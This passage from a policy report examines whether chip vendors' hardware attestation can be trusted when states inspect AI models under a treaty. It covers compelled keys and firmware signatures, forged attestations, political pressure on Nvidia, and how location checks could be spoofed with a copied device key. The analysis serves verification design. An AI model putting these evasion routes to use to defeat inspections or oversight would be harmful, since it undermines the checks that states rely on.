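| Dual_EC_DRBG at RSA | Paid, and perhaps deceived | Unknown | About 7 years from the standard; the weakness was public after 1 | None known |
| The 2012 change at Juniper | Deceived by an intruder | Apparently nobody | About 3 years | Reportedly China |

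Crypto AG most closely resembles a chip vendor obeying its home government, and its backdoor lasted by far the longest. A modern vendor would find it harder to keep such a secret because outside researchers now take chips and firmware apart for a living, while Crypto AG's engineers had to fight their own management to fix weak algorithms. But discovery doesn't always lead to action, since Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in NIST's standard for about seven years after Shumow and Ferguson publicly explained how its backdoor could work.

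The times in the table also probably understate how long backdoors stay hidden, because the table covers only operations that somebody exposed. It would not include a backdoor that nobody has found after 30 years.

All the documented cases involved eavesdropping, and none involved a false result in an official inspection. That may be because no treaty has yet relied on a commercial chip for its results. Forgery is also riskier for the government, because a forged attestation gives the inspecting state a signed false statement to examine, while eavesdropping with a secret key leaves no such evidence. Based on these cases, a chip vendor's home government is more likely to steal the test questions or the model than to fake the score.

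A chip vendor's home government also has a selfish reason to hesitate before asking for a backdoor. If the United States had Nvidia add one that could make Chinese models fail their tests, China would have thousands of the chips and a strong incentive to take them apart. If China found the backdoor, it could secretly use it to make its own models pass.

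## What governments can make chip companies do

Two spy agencies owned Crypto AG, so nobody had to force it to cheat. Nvidia, Intel and AMD have shareholders and foreign customers, so a home government might have to compel one of them to forge an attestation. American, British and Chinese laws all let officials demand a company's help in secret. US courts have made one company surrender an encryption key and ordered another to write and sign special software. There is no public record of a government ordering a company to sign something false, but a government that had the company's signing key could sign the false statement itself.

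### Surveillance law in the United States

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let American intelligence agencies make communications companies help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing directives to companies continue until they expire, and the surveillance court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The court last approved the programme on 17 March 2026 (Nextgov, *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, 2026), so collection can continue for a year from that date. People on all sides of the debate expected any company that challenged a directive after the lapse to lose (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*,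 2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

A directive can demand any information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and the company must keep the collection secret. Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey. The legal definition on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents, first lists phone companies, messaging services and companies that rent out computing. Congress extended the definition in 2024, after the surveillance courts ruled that one unnamed company fell outside it. According to PolicyRisk's *§1881 Definitions*, it now also covers others with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications, with some exclusions.

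A vendor that sells a chip and has no further involvement with it is not a provider if the definition is read narrowly. A broad reading could cover a vendor that writes the chip's firmware and checks its certificates online, since this gives the vendor some access. Nvidia has also rented out computing, and would be a provider for at least that business. One bill before Congress would narrow the definition.

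Suppose China is inspecting an American model on Nvidia GPUs. China's secret questions are foreign intelligence, and a copied device key or special firmware might help an agency collect them, so a demand for either would at least fit the purpose of Section 702. A false pass wouldn't collect any intelligence, and the section offers no evident basis for ordering one. In 2017 the agencies told Senator Ron Wyden that they had not so far asked the surveillance court to make a provider alter its encryption under Section 702.

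If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target under an older part of FISA. That may be little obstacle here, because the government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which is easy when the target is an official Chinese inspection team. That part of FISA also lets the court require help from a carrier, a landlord, a custodian or any "other specified person". Read literally, that phrase covers a chip vendor more easily than Section 702 does, although a court might limit it to people in a similar position to a carrier or landlord.

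The vendor could challenge either kind of order in the surveillance court, but it couldn't warn China. In 2008 Yahoo challenged a demand under a predecessor of Section 702, and the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost, and the public didn't learn until 2013 which company had brought the case.

### Apple's signature and Lavabit's key

American courts can also order help under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets them issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In February 2016, a federal magistrate in California used it to order Apple to help the FBI unlock the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino.

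The magistrate ordered Apple to supply software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong passcodes, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The software was to work only on that phone. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to make it. The phone would run only software signed by Apple, so the FBI needed Apple's signing key as well as its engineers.

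An order for special firmware for one GPU would look much the same. Apple argued that forcing it to write and sign code it considered dangerous was compelled speech, which violated the First Amendment. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case in March 2016, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. A month earlier, a magistrate in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered granting such a power and hadn't done so.

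In a footnote to one of its briefs, the Justice Department said that Apple could, if it preferred, hand over its source code and signing key instead, and the FBI would make the software itself. The department cited the case of Lavabit, a small American email company.

In the summer of 2013, the FBI wanted information about one Lavabit customer, Edward Snowden. It obtained orders and a warrant requiring the owner, Ladar Levison, to surrender the private key that protected all of the company's roughly 400,000 users. Levison first gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the key in type too small to read. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. After two days, Levison handed over a usable copy and shut the company down. A gag order stopped him from explaining why. In 2014 an appeal court upheld the penalty on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government was entitled to the key.

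With that key, the FBI could have set up a server that users' computers would have accepted as Lavabit's. The FBI promised to use the key only to collect information about the one account, and there is no evidence that it broke that promise. When the court papers became public, the company that had certified Lavabit's key revoked the certificate. No outside company could do the same for Nvidia's root key, so inspectors would have to stop trusting it themselves, and they might never find out that a government had obtained it.

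The All Writs Act would be an awkward tool for cheating on a treaty. Orders under the Act support a case already before a court, such as a criminal investigation with a search warrant, and Apple was free to publish the order it received and campaign against it. A government that wanted to keep its purpose secret would probably prefer the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

### Orders to supply, and orders to stop

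Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept a government contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. The Act also protects the company from liability for what it does to comply. Specially signed firmware is arguably a product the government can order in this way. But Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and no vendor openly sells false attestations.

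In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic remove limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic refused and described the threat in public. The Pentagon never carried it out, so the courts still haven't decided whether the Act can force a technology company to change its product.

The government can also use export controls to stop a company from supplying something. The Commerce Department can do this with a letter to a single company. It sent Nvidia one in April 2025 about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia told investors within a week that the letter could cost it $5.5 billion. In May 2025 the department used similar letters to make the main suppliers of chip-design software cut off Chinese customers, but it reversed the decision in July.

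Such an order could probably stop a vendor from sending firmware updates to data centres in China or answering their requests for certificates, but it can't make the vendor produce a signature. Refusal of service therefore has a clearer legal basis than theft or forgery, and the government could order it openly.

### Britain's secret notices

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help carry out future warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and the company can't reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission.

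In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a British notice in January demanding access to cloud backups anywhere in the world, including those under Advanced Data Protection, a setting for which Apple keeps no keys. Apple has not confirmed receiving the notice, because the law forbids it to. It stopped offering the setting in Britain and took the case to a tribunal. In April the tribunal refused to keep the bare details of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new one, limited to British users.

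The Act defines a telecommunications operator very broadly. The definition would cover a cloud company, but it is doubtful that it covers a company that only sells chips. If it does, the duty to help with hacking warrants might extend to signing firmware for a target's machine, but the Act does not mention making a false statement to a foreign government.

Apple is an American company, so this case matters to a state choosing a vendor from any country. The vendor may face secret orders from its home government and from any other country where it has customers, staff or offices. Apple responded by withdrawing a service, which outsiders could see. A chip vendor that refused to weaken its attestations could also withdraw them, and inspectors would notice even if nobody could tell them why.

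### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep the secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. The law does not limit the type of help, so on a broad reading agencies could request a root key, a firmware signature or a forged attestation. The law also applies to the Chinese subsidiaries of American vendors.

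Soon after the law appeared, the China scholar Murray Scot Tanner argued for reading it broadly. Tanner saw it as a move from defence to offence, because citizens were mostly asked to help protect against threats under earlier security laws, but could be made to take part in spying under this one.

In 2018 Huawei's lawyers, the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, argued for a narrow reading of China's National Intelligence Law. They stated in a declaration for the US Federal Communications Commission that no Chinese law let the government order a company to plant backdoors in telecoms equipment. They relied on the phrase "in accordance with the law" and on Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

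Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a company can't realistically refuse the Communist Party and has no independent court to turn to. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law centre thinks foreigners exaggerate Article 7 and reads it as a general statement of duty, but agrees that the lack of effective limits on the state is the more serious problem. Their point seems right, and it means an American inspector could learn little about the risk by studying Article 7 more closely.

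The Chinese government replies that critics quote Article 7 without Article 8. In March 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, said that the government had not asked Chinese companies to spy on other countries and never would. The following year China proposed an international data security initiative in which companies would promise not to install backdoors in their products.

Other Chinese laws are more specific. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security agencies. The version in force since January 2026 has higher fines and a new article placing cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership. It also forbids suppliers from putting malicious programs in their products, which supports the narrow reading. The Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecoms and internet companies to provide help, including decryption. A chip vendor with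 a cloud business, such as Huawei, would have duties under both laws.

China's Cryptography Law of 2019 bars officials who regulate cryptography from making companies disclose source code or other proprietary information about commercial encryption. This protection applies only to those regulators, not to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

Since September 2021, companies have also had to report security flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. They may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security. Two months after the rule took effect, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used free software, and told its maintainers. The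 industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

A vendor that obeys this routine reporting rule gives officials early notice of flaws that might let them extract keys or load false firmware before inspectors know that anything is wrong. The rule itself doesn't give the government any keys.

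### Has a government ever ordered a false signature?

The nearest equivalent to a chip vendor's certificate authority is a company that certifies websites. *Certified Lies*, a paper by Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm first released in 2010, describes a "compelled certificate creation attack", in which a government orders such a company to certify a false key so that the government can impersonate a website. Soghoian and Stamm found no confirmed case. Their best evidence was a brochure for an American interception device, which suggested that customers might obtain the keys they needed by court order.

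In 2013 Google discovered false certificates for its websites, signed under the authority of France's cyber security agency. The agency blamed human error and said that the French treasury had used the certificates to inspect traffic on its own network. In this case a state body signed the false certificates itself instead of ordering a company to do it.

Australia's 2018 Assistance and Access Act lets the authorities require technical help from a wide range of companies, including makers of components. One type of help is concealing a covert operation, but the Act excludes making a false or misleading statement from that type. The American, British and Chinese laws described above contain no comparable exclusion.

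An American vendor would have good arguments against such an order. Courts have long let the government forbid companies to disclose surveillance, but forcing a company to say something it knows is false intrudes much more on free speech. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI could not use a car's emergency-assistance system to eavesdrop, because doing so disabled the service for the customer. The wiretap law allowed only a minimum of interference with the service, and FISA has the same wording. A vendor could argue that forging its attestations would ruin the service completely.

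These arguments help only if the vendor itself has to make the false statement. An order to hand over a device key is an order to hand over data, and Lavabit is at least a partial precedent for that. With the key, the agency could sign the false attestation itself. An agency might also ask for help collecting China's questions without mentioning attestation.

The table gives a reading of each power as it would apply to a chip vendor. Most of these uses are untested.

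| Power | Root or device key | Firmware signature | False attestation | Can the vendor talk about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA | Arguable, to collect secrets | Arguable, to collect secrets | No evident basis | No |
| Warrants and wiretap orders | Lavabit surrendered a similar key | Unclear | No known case | Not under a gag order |
| All Writs Act | Raised as an option in the Apple case | A magistrate ordered one; no appeal court ruled | No known case | Yes, unless a judge seals the case |
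| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Arguable, as a product | Doubtful | Yes, unless the contract is secret |
| Export controls | No | Can block updates | No, but can block genuine certificates | Usually |
| British capability notice | Arguable | Arguable | No evident basis | No |
| China's duty to assist | Yes, on the broad reading | Yes, on the broad reading | Yes, on the broad reading | No |

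### Washington as shareholder and gatekeeper

A government can also influence a vendor without a legal order. In August 2025, Donald Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past investments in China. Tan visited the White House four days later and kept his job. Later that month, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel, paying $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares. The money came from subsidies that Intel had already won but not yet received.

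On paper, the US government is a passive owner of Intel. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The published terms do not give it access to Intel's keys. But the agreement came after the president publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and a foreign government would be naive to judge US influence over the company by the voting rules alone.

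The US government has also put pressure on Nvidia and AMD through its control over exports. In August 2025 both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. The government later collected this share as a tariff, with the chips passing through the United States for testing on their way to China. Chinese buyers might fear tampering during that stop, because the NSA has intercepted routers in the past. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that, earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of almost a million chips to Chinese companies. With that much revenue dependent on official permission, Nvidia would find it hard to refuse an informal request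 from the government.

### How Nvidia got its chief executive back

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had always led it, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, but the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). China has denied the espionage claims. In written testimony to the Senate, Jensen Huang admitted having affairs but denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing that she was a spy (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

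The following week, Nvidia's chairman ruled out rehiring Huang because his behaviour was inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Less than a week later, on 23 November, the board announced that it had voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, based on that input, that his return posed no national security risk. It didn't name the officials or describe their evidence.

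Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before, in a post quoted in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Afterwards Trump took credit for the reinstatement, telling CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". The White House communications director called the president "totally involved" (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

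Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that Trump joined the board meeting by phone, but this is less certain. Trump wouldn't confirm it and told CNBC only that he was "represented at the board". CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of planning by administration officials. Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

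The board had other reasons to change its mind. *Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after Trump intervention in abrupt board reversal* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, mentions pressure from investors and a petition with more than 180,000 signatures. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply after the resignation and rose 33% on Huang's return. One market strategist told Reuters that it would be impossible to know how much the administration's intervention had mattered.

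No public report links these events to Nvidia's keys or firmware, and the Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. The events still matter to an inspecting state because the president took a side in the choice of Nvidia's chief executive, the board relied on his officials' assurances, and the reinstated chief executive now has some reason to be grateful. If China had to judge whether Nvidia would refuse a private request from the White House, it would surely count this against the company.

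At the hearing on 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's written statement promised that Nvidia would "comply fully" with government policy. Both were talking about export controls, but China would probably interpret their words as a more general promise to comply.

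The United States has reason to worry too. If the allegation about Alice Huang is true, a Chinese agent got very close to Jensen Huang, the head of the most important American chip company. Nvidia's independent directors are still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him. Nvidia has since set up a national security committee, and Jensen Huang has promised that the company's chief security officer will report directly to him. These steps may make it harder for a foreign agent to reach the keys, but they may also bring Nvidia closer to American security agencies, which a Chinese inspector would not want.

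### Owners and Party committees in China

The Chinese state owns parts of the country's chip industry. The largest shareholder in Phytium, which designs server processors, belongs to the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. The largest shareholder in Hygon, another processor company, has been a computer maker that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national investment fund has also put large sums into chip companies since 2014.

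Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, describes itself as a private company owned by its employees. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke disputed this in 2019. They found that a trade union committee formally held almost all the shares, and that employees had only a contractual right to part of the profits. They argued that Huawei might in effect belong to the state, since Chinese trade unions answer to the Communist Party. Huawei replied that the union committee is only a legal vehicle for the employees' holdings and doesn't make business decisions.

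Companies in China, including private ones, must also provide the conditions a Communist Party organisation needs to operate. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before management makes them, and the committee's secretary is often also the company's chairman. The committee's formal role is smaller in a private company. Huawei has said that its committee deals with staff ethics and takes no part in running the business.

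A Party committee gives the state a permanent channel into the company, including people who could pass on a request without a written order, though its members may not know where the signing keys are or have permission to use them. The US government has no such body inside Intel or Nvidia and has had to rely on shares, licences and phone calls, most of which newspapers reported within days. An American inspector relying on a Chinese vendor would be much less likely to read about such pressure.

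## China's accusation against Nvidia and the American plan to track chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The dispute did not involve a treaty, but it is the best public example of how a rival state treats a foreign vendor's assurances.

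### What the regulator alleged

In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the CAC claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features and, citing unnamed American AI experts, said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The CAC asked Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, under Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information (Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025)).

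The CAC may have been thinking of a May 2025 Reuters report. In it, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology for tracking chips, and outside experts agreed. Foster also wanted a future law to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. If this was the CAC's source, the regulator treated a proposal for a shutdown feature as evidence that the feature existed.

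The CAC doesn't appear to have published any technical evidence since. Even Chinese commentators were careful at first. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussing what would follow "if" the chips really had backdoor risks. But ten days after the summons, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. The last two complaints seem odd additions for anyone who believes a backdoor has been found.

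The CAC's claims about American intentions were better supported. On 5 August a senior US official confirmed that Washington was exploring better location tracking for chips, including possible software or physical changes (Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025)). A week later, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The devices were separate from the chips and could have been installed without Nvidia's knowledge, but they gave China a recent reason to suspect American hardware.

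### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune (2025)). David Reber, the company's chief security officer, then made a broader argument in a post Nvidia published on 5 August, answering both the CAC's suspicions and the Americans who wanted Nvidia to build remote controls into its chips.

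Reber argued that a hidden control is always a weakness, because the vendor can't ensure that only the right people will find or use it, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Reber considered features for finding or wiping a lost phone different, because the owner knows about them and can choose whether to use them.

An intruder's change to Juniper's firewalls supports this argument, because the intruder could take over an existing weakness. Clipper is a weaker example than Reber suggests, because its known flaw helped users escape surveillance but didn't let strangers listen in.

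But the main problem with the argument is that it gives only reasons why a backdoor would be unwise, when China had asked for proof that the H20 didn't have one. Governments have gone ahead with unwise backdoors before. Neither Nvidia nor the CAC has published anything more convincing, though Nvidia may have given the CAC more in private.

Nvidia's chips also already have a single point of control, the firmware signing key. An H20 that had no off switch in July 2025 could have received an off switch in its next firmware update. Even if Nvidia's denial was true, China would still have had to worry about what the company might sign later.

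### The Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal the CAC mentioned was probably the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to catch smugglers. The original text, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The verification mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else or been tampered with.

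Congress then loosened the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) added audits and written certifications by companies as alternatives to tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. This version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

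Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could satisfy the March text with "periodic" audits and no electronic tracking. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the quoted wording supports this reading. Audits on a predictable schedule would also give a smuggler time to return the chips before each one.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft bill that avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited any feature that could weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process. The draft left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, for a later study. CSIS is paraphrasing, and the bill's own wording may be tighter, but a Chinese official would surely notice that this description seems to allow disabling a chip with due process. Due process under American law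 would do little to reassure a foreign government that expects American officials to give the order.

The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress still has to release and pass the final text.

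### What Nvidia reportedly told Congress in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Foster told the magazine in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could track chips.

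Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, is the only source for this claim. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine. The claim is still easy to believe, because the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia had also announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers could install to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in.

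If Foster is right, American lawmakers got a franker answer about what the chips could do than Nvidia's trade association gave the public. An inspecting state would have to assume that it too could get less frank answers than American lawmakers get, including about keys and firmware.

On 30 November 2026, a few days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company also created a team for national security and global intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

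Nvidia's location software doesn't contradict the company's 2025 denial. Nvidia announced the software openly, customers install it themselves, and Nvidia has said it can't use the software to control the machines. But within 16 months of the summons, Nvidia went from rejecting China's suspicions to requiring some foreign customers to run location software that can support US government audits. A Chinese regulator could fairly conclude that an assurance from Nvidia describes its policy at the time and may not outlast pressure from Washington.

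### How a delay can limit where a chip is

Fleet Intelligence checks GPU locations from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Suppose a company in Malaysia has a licence for a GPU, and the United States wants to know whether somebody has moved it to Shenzhen, in southern China.

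1. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the GPU a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The GPU signs the number with its attestation key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives.
4. It checks the signature and follows the certificate chain to Nvidia's root key.
5. It calculates the greatest distance that a signal could have covered in that time.

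No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then:

greatest distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The GPU is therefore within 1,500 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even if the GPU signed instantly. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light and cables rarely run straight, so the real distance is normally much shorter than this upper limit.

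Somebody can always delay a chip's reply, so the chip can seem further away than it is but never closer. The method can confirm that a chip is near its declared address, but it can't prove that somebody has moved the chip away. Several landmarks in different places can narrow down the area. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses the available methods. According to Voltgrid News, it estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so to approach this accuracy, the landmark has to be close by, and the time the chip takes to sign becomes a serious problem.

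Without the signature, the smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for the GPU. If that computer forwarded each number to the real GPU in Shenzhen, the extra distance would make the reply late. To fool the check, the smuggler would need a copy of the GPU's attestation key in Malaysia, and the check would then pass wherever the GPU was. Location checks therefore depend on the same keys as attestation, and a vendor that could forge an attestation could also forge a location.

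The check can't turn a chip off. The GPU receives a number and returns a signature, and if it doesn't respond, the landmark can detect only the lack of a response. To make an off switch, the vendor would have to add firmware that stops the GPU from working unless it has recently passed a check. Foster wants something close to this, and plans to propose a law next year requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with verification before the chip can connect.

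The CAC was therefore wrong if it meant that tracking and remote shutdown are a single existing technology. But adding remote shutdown to chips that can be tracked would take only one signed firmware update and perhaps another act of Congress.

### What China let its companies buy

About two weeks before the summons, the American government had told Nvidia that it could resume selling the H20. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and wasn't selling China even its third-best chips. The *Financial Times* later reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and that the remarks helped prompt them to discourage purchases of the H20.

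Beijing mostly used guidance and private instructions instead of published bans, so accounts of what it did rely heavily on unnamed sources. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the CAC told big technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Regulators had just compared Chinese AI chips with the Nvidia products that US rules allowed, and concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better.

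In November Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed.

The H200 was harder for China to refuse because it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and new licensing rules followed in January (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Chinese customs officers first told shipping agents that the chip wasn't permitted, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that China had approved the purchase of several hundred thousand H200s, mainly by large internet companies. Officials had also discussed requiring buyers to buy a quota of Chinese chips.

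Approval from both governments still didn't lead to steady sales. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China and didn't know whether Beijing would let any in. By December, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Faisal doesn't explain why the H200 sales stopped, so the halt isn't good evidence of what Beijing wanted.

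### Was China really afraid of a backdoor?

China had reason to be suspicious. The NSA had intercepted network equipment in transit, US officials had hidden trackers in shipments of servers, and Congress was considering a law to make the location of chips verifiable abroad. China's rules on American chips were also strictest for government work and state-funded data centres, where a backdoor would do the most harm.

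Fear of Nvidia can't easily explain why China turned down the H20 and then approved the H200. Nvidia designs both chips and signs their firmware. If the CAC thought Nvidia might shut chips down remotely, large purchases of a much better chip should have worried it more. Nvidia announced no new safeguard between the two decisions. China might have believed that internet companies could contain the risk by blocking outside connections, but they could have done that with the H20 too.

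Industrial policy better explains the choice of chips. Beijing discouraged the Nvidia products it thought Chinese companies could replace and allowed limited imports of the one they couldn't. Requiring Chinese chips in state-funded data centres guaranteed customers for Chinese manufacturers, and a quota would have done the same. A security warning supports this policy by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips they might not otherwise choose.

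Bargaining probably explains China's investigation of Nvidia better than it explains the purchasing rules. In September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. But Reuters reported the rule for state-funded data centres only days after the truce, which was a strange time to tighten restrictions if Beijing mainly wanted them as something to trade away.

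The three motives can coexist, and different Chinese agencies may have had different ones. Industrial policy seems the strongest overall. Nvidia's denial had no visible effect. Nobody in the Chinese government has publicly accepted it, and China approved Nvidia chips without withdrawing the accusation.

China's purchases of Nvidia chips don't show that it would accept Nvidia's signature on a chip's report as evidence under a treaty. A Chinese company that distrusts the H200 can disconnect it from outside networks and still use it to train models. That precaution wouldn't protect China if it were inspecting an American model on an Nvidia chip in an American data centre, because the inspection would depend on the chip's report being true.

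## China's own trusted computing standards and enclaves

China began replacing foreign roots of trust long before it accused Nvidia. Since the 2000s, Chinese engineers have developed a counterpart to the security chip in most PCs, national cryptographic algorithms for it to use and, more recently, enclaves. With these, China can check its own computers without an American vendor's signature. But if China offered the United States an attestation from one of these enclaves, American inspectors would have to trust a signature from a Chinese company like Hygon or Huawei, just as China has to trust Nvidia's when it relies on Nvidia's attestations.

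### The case for a separate root of trust

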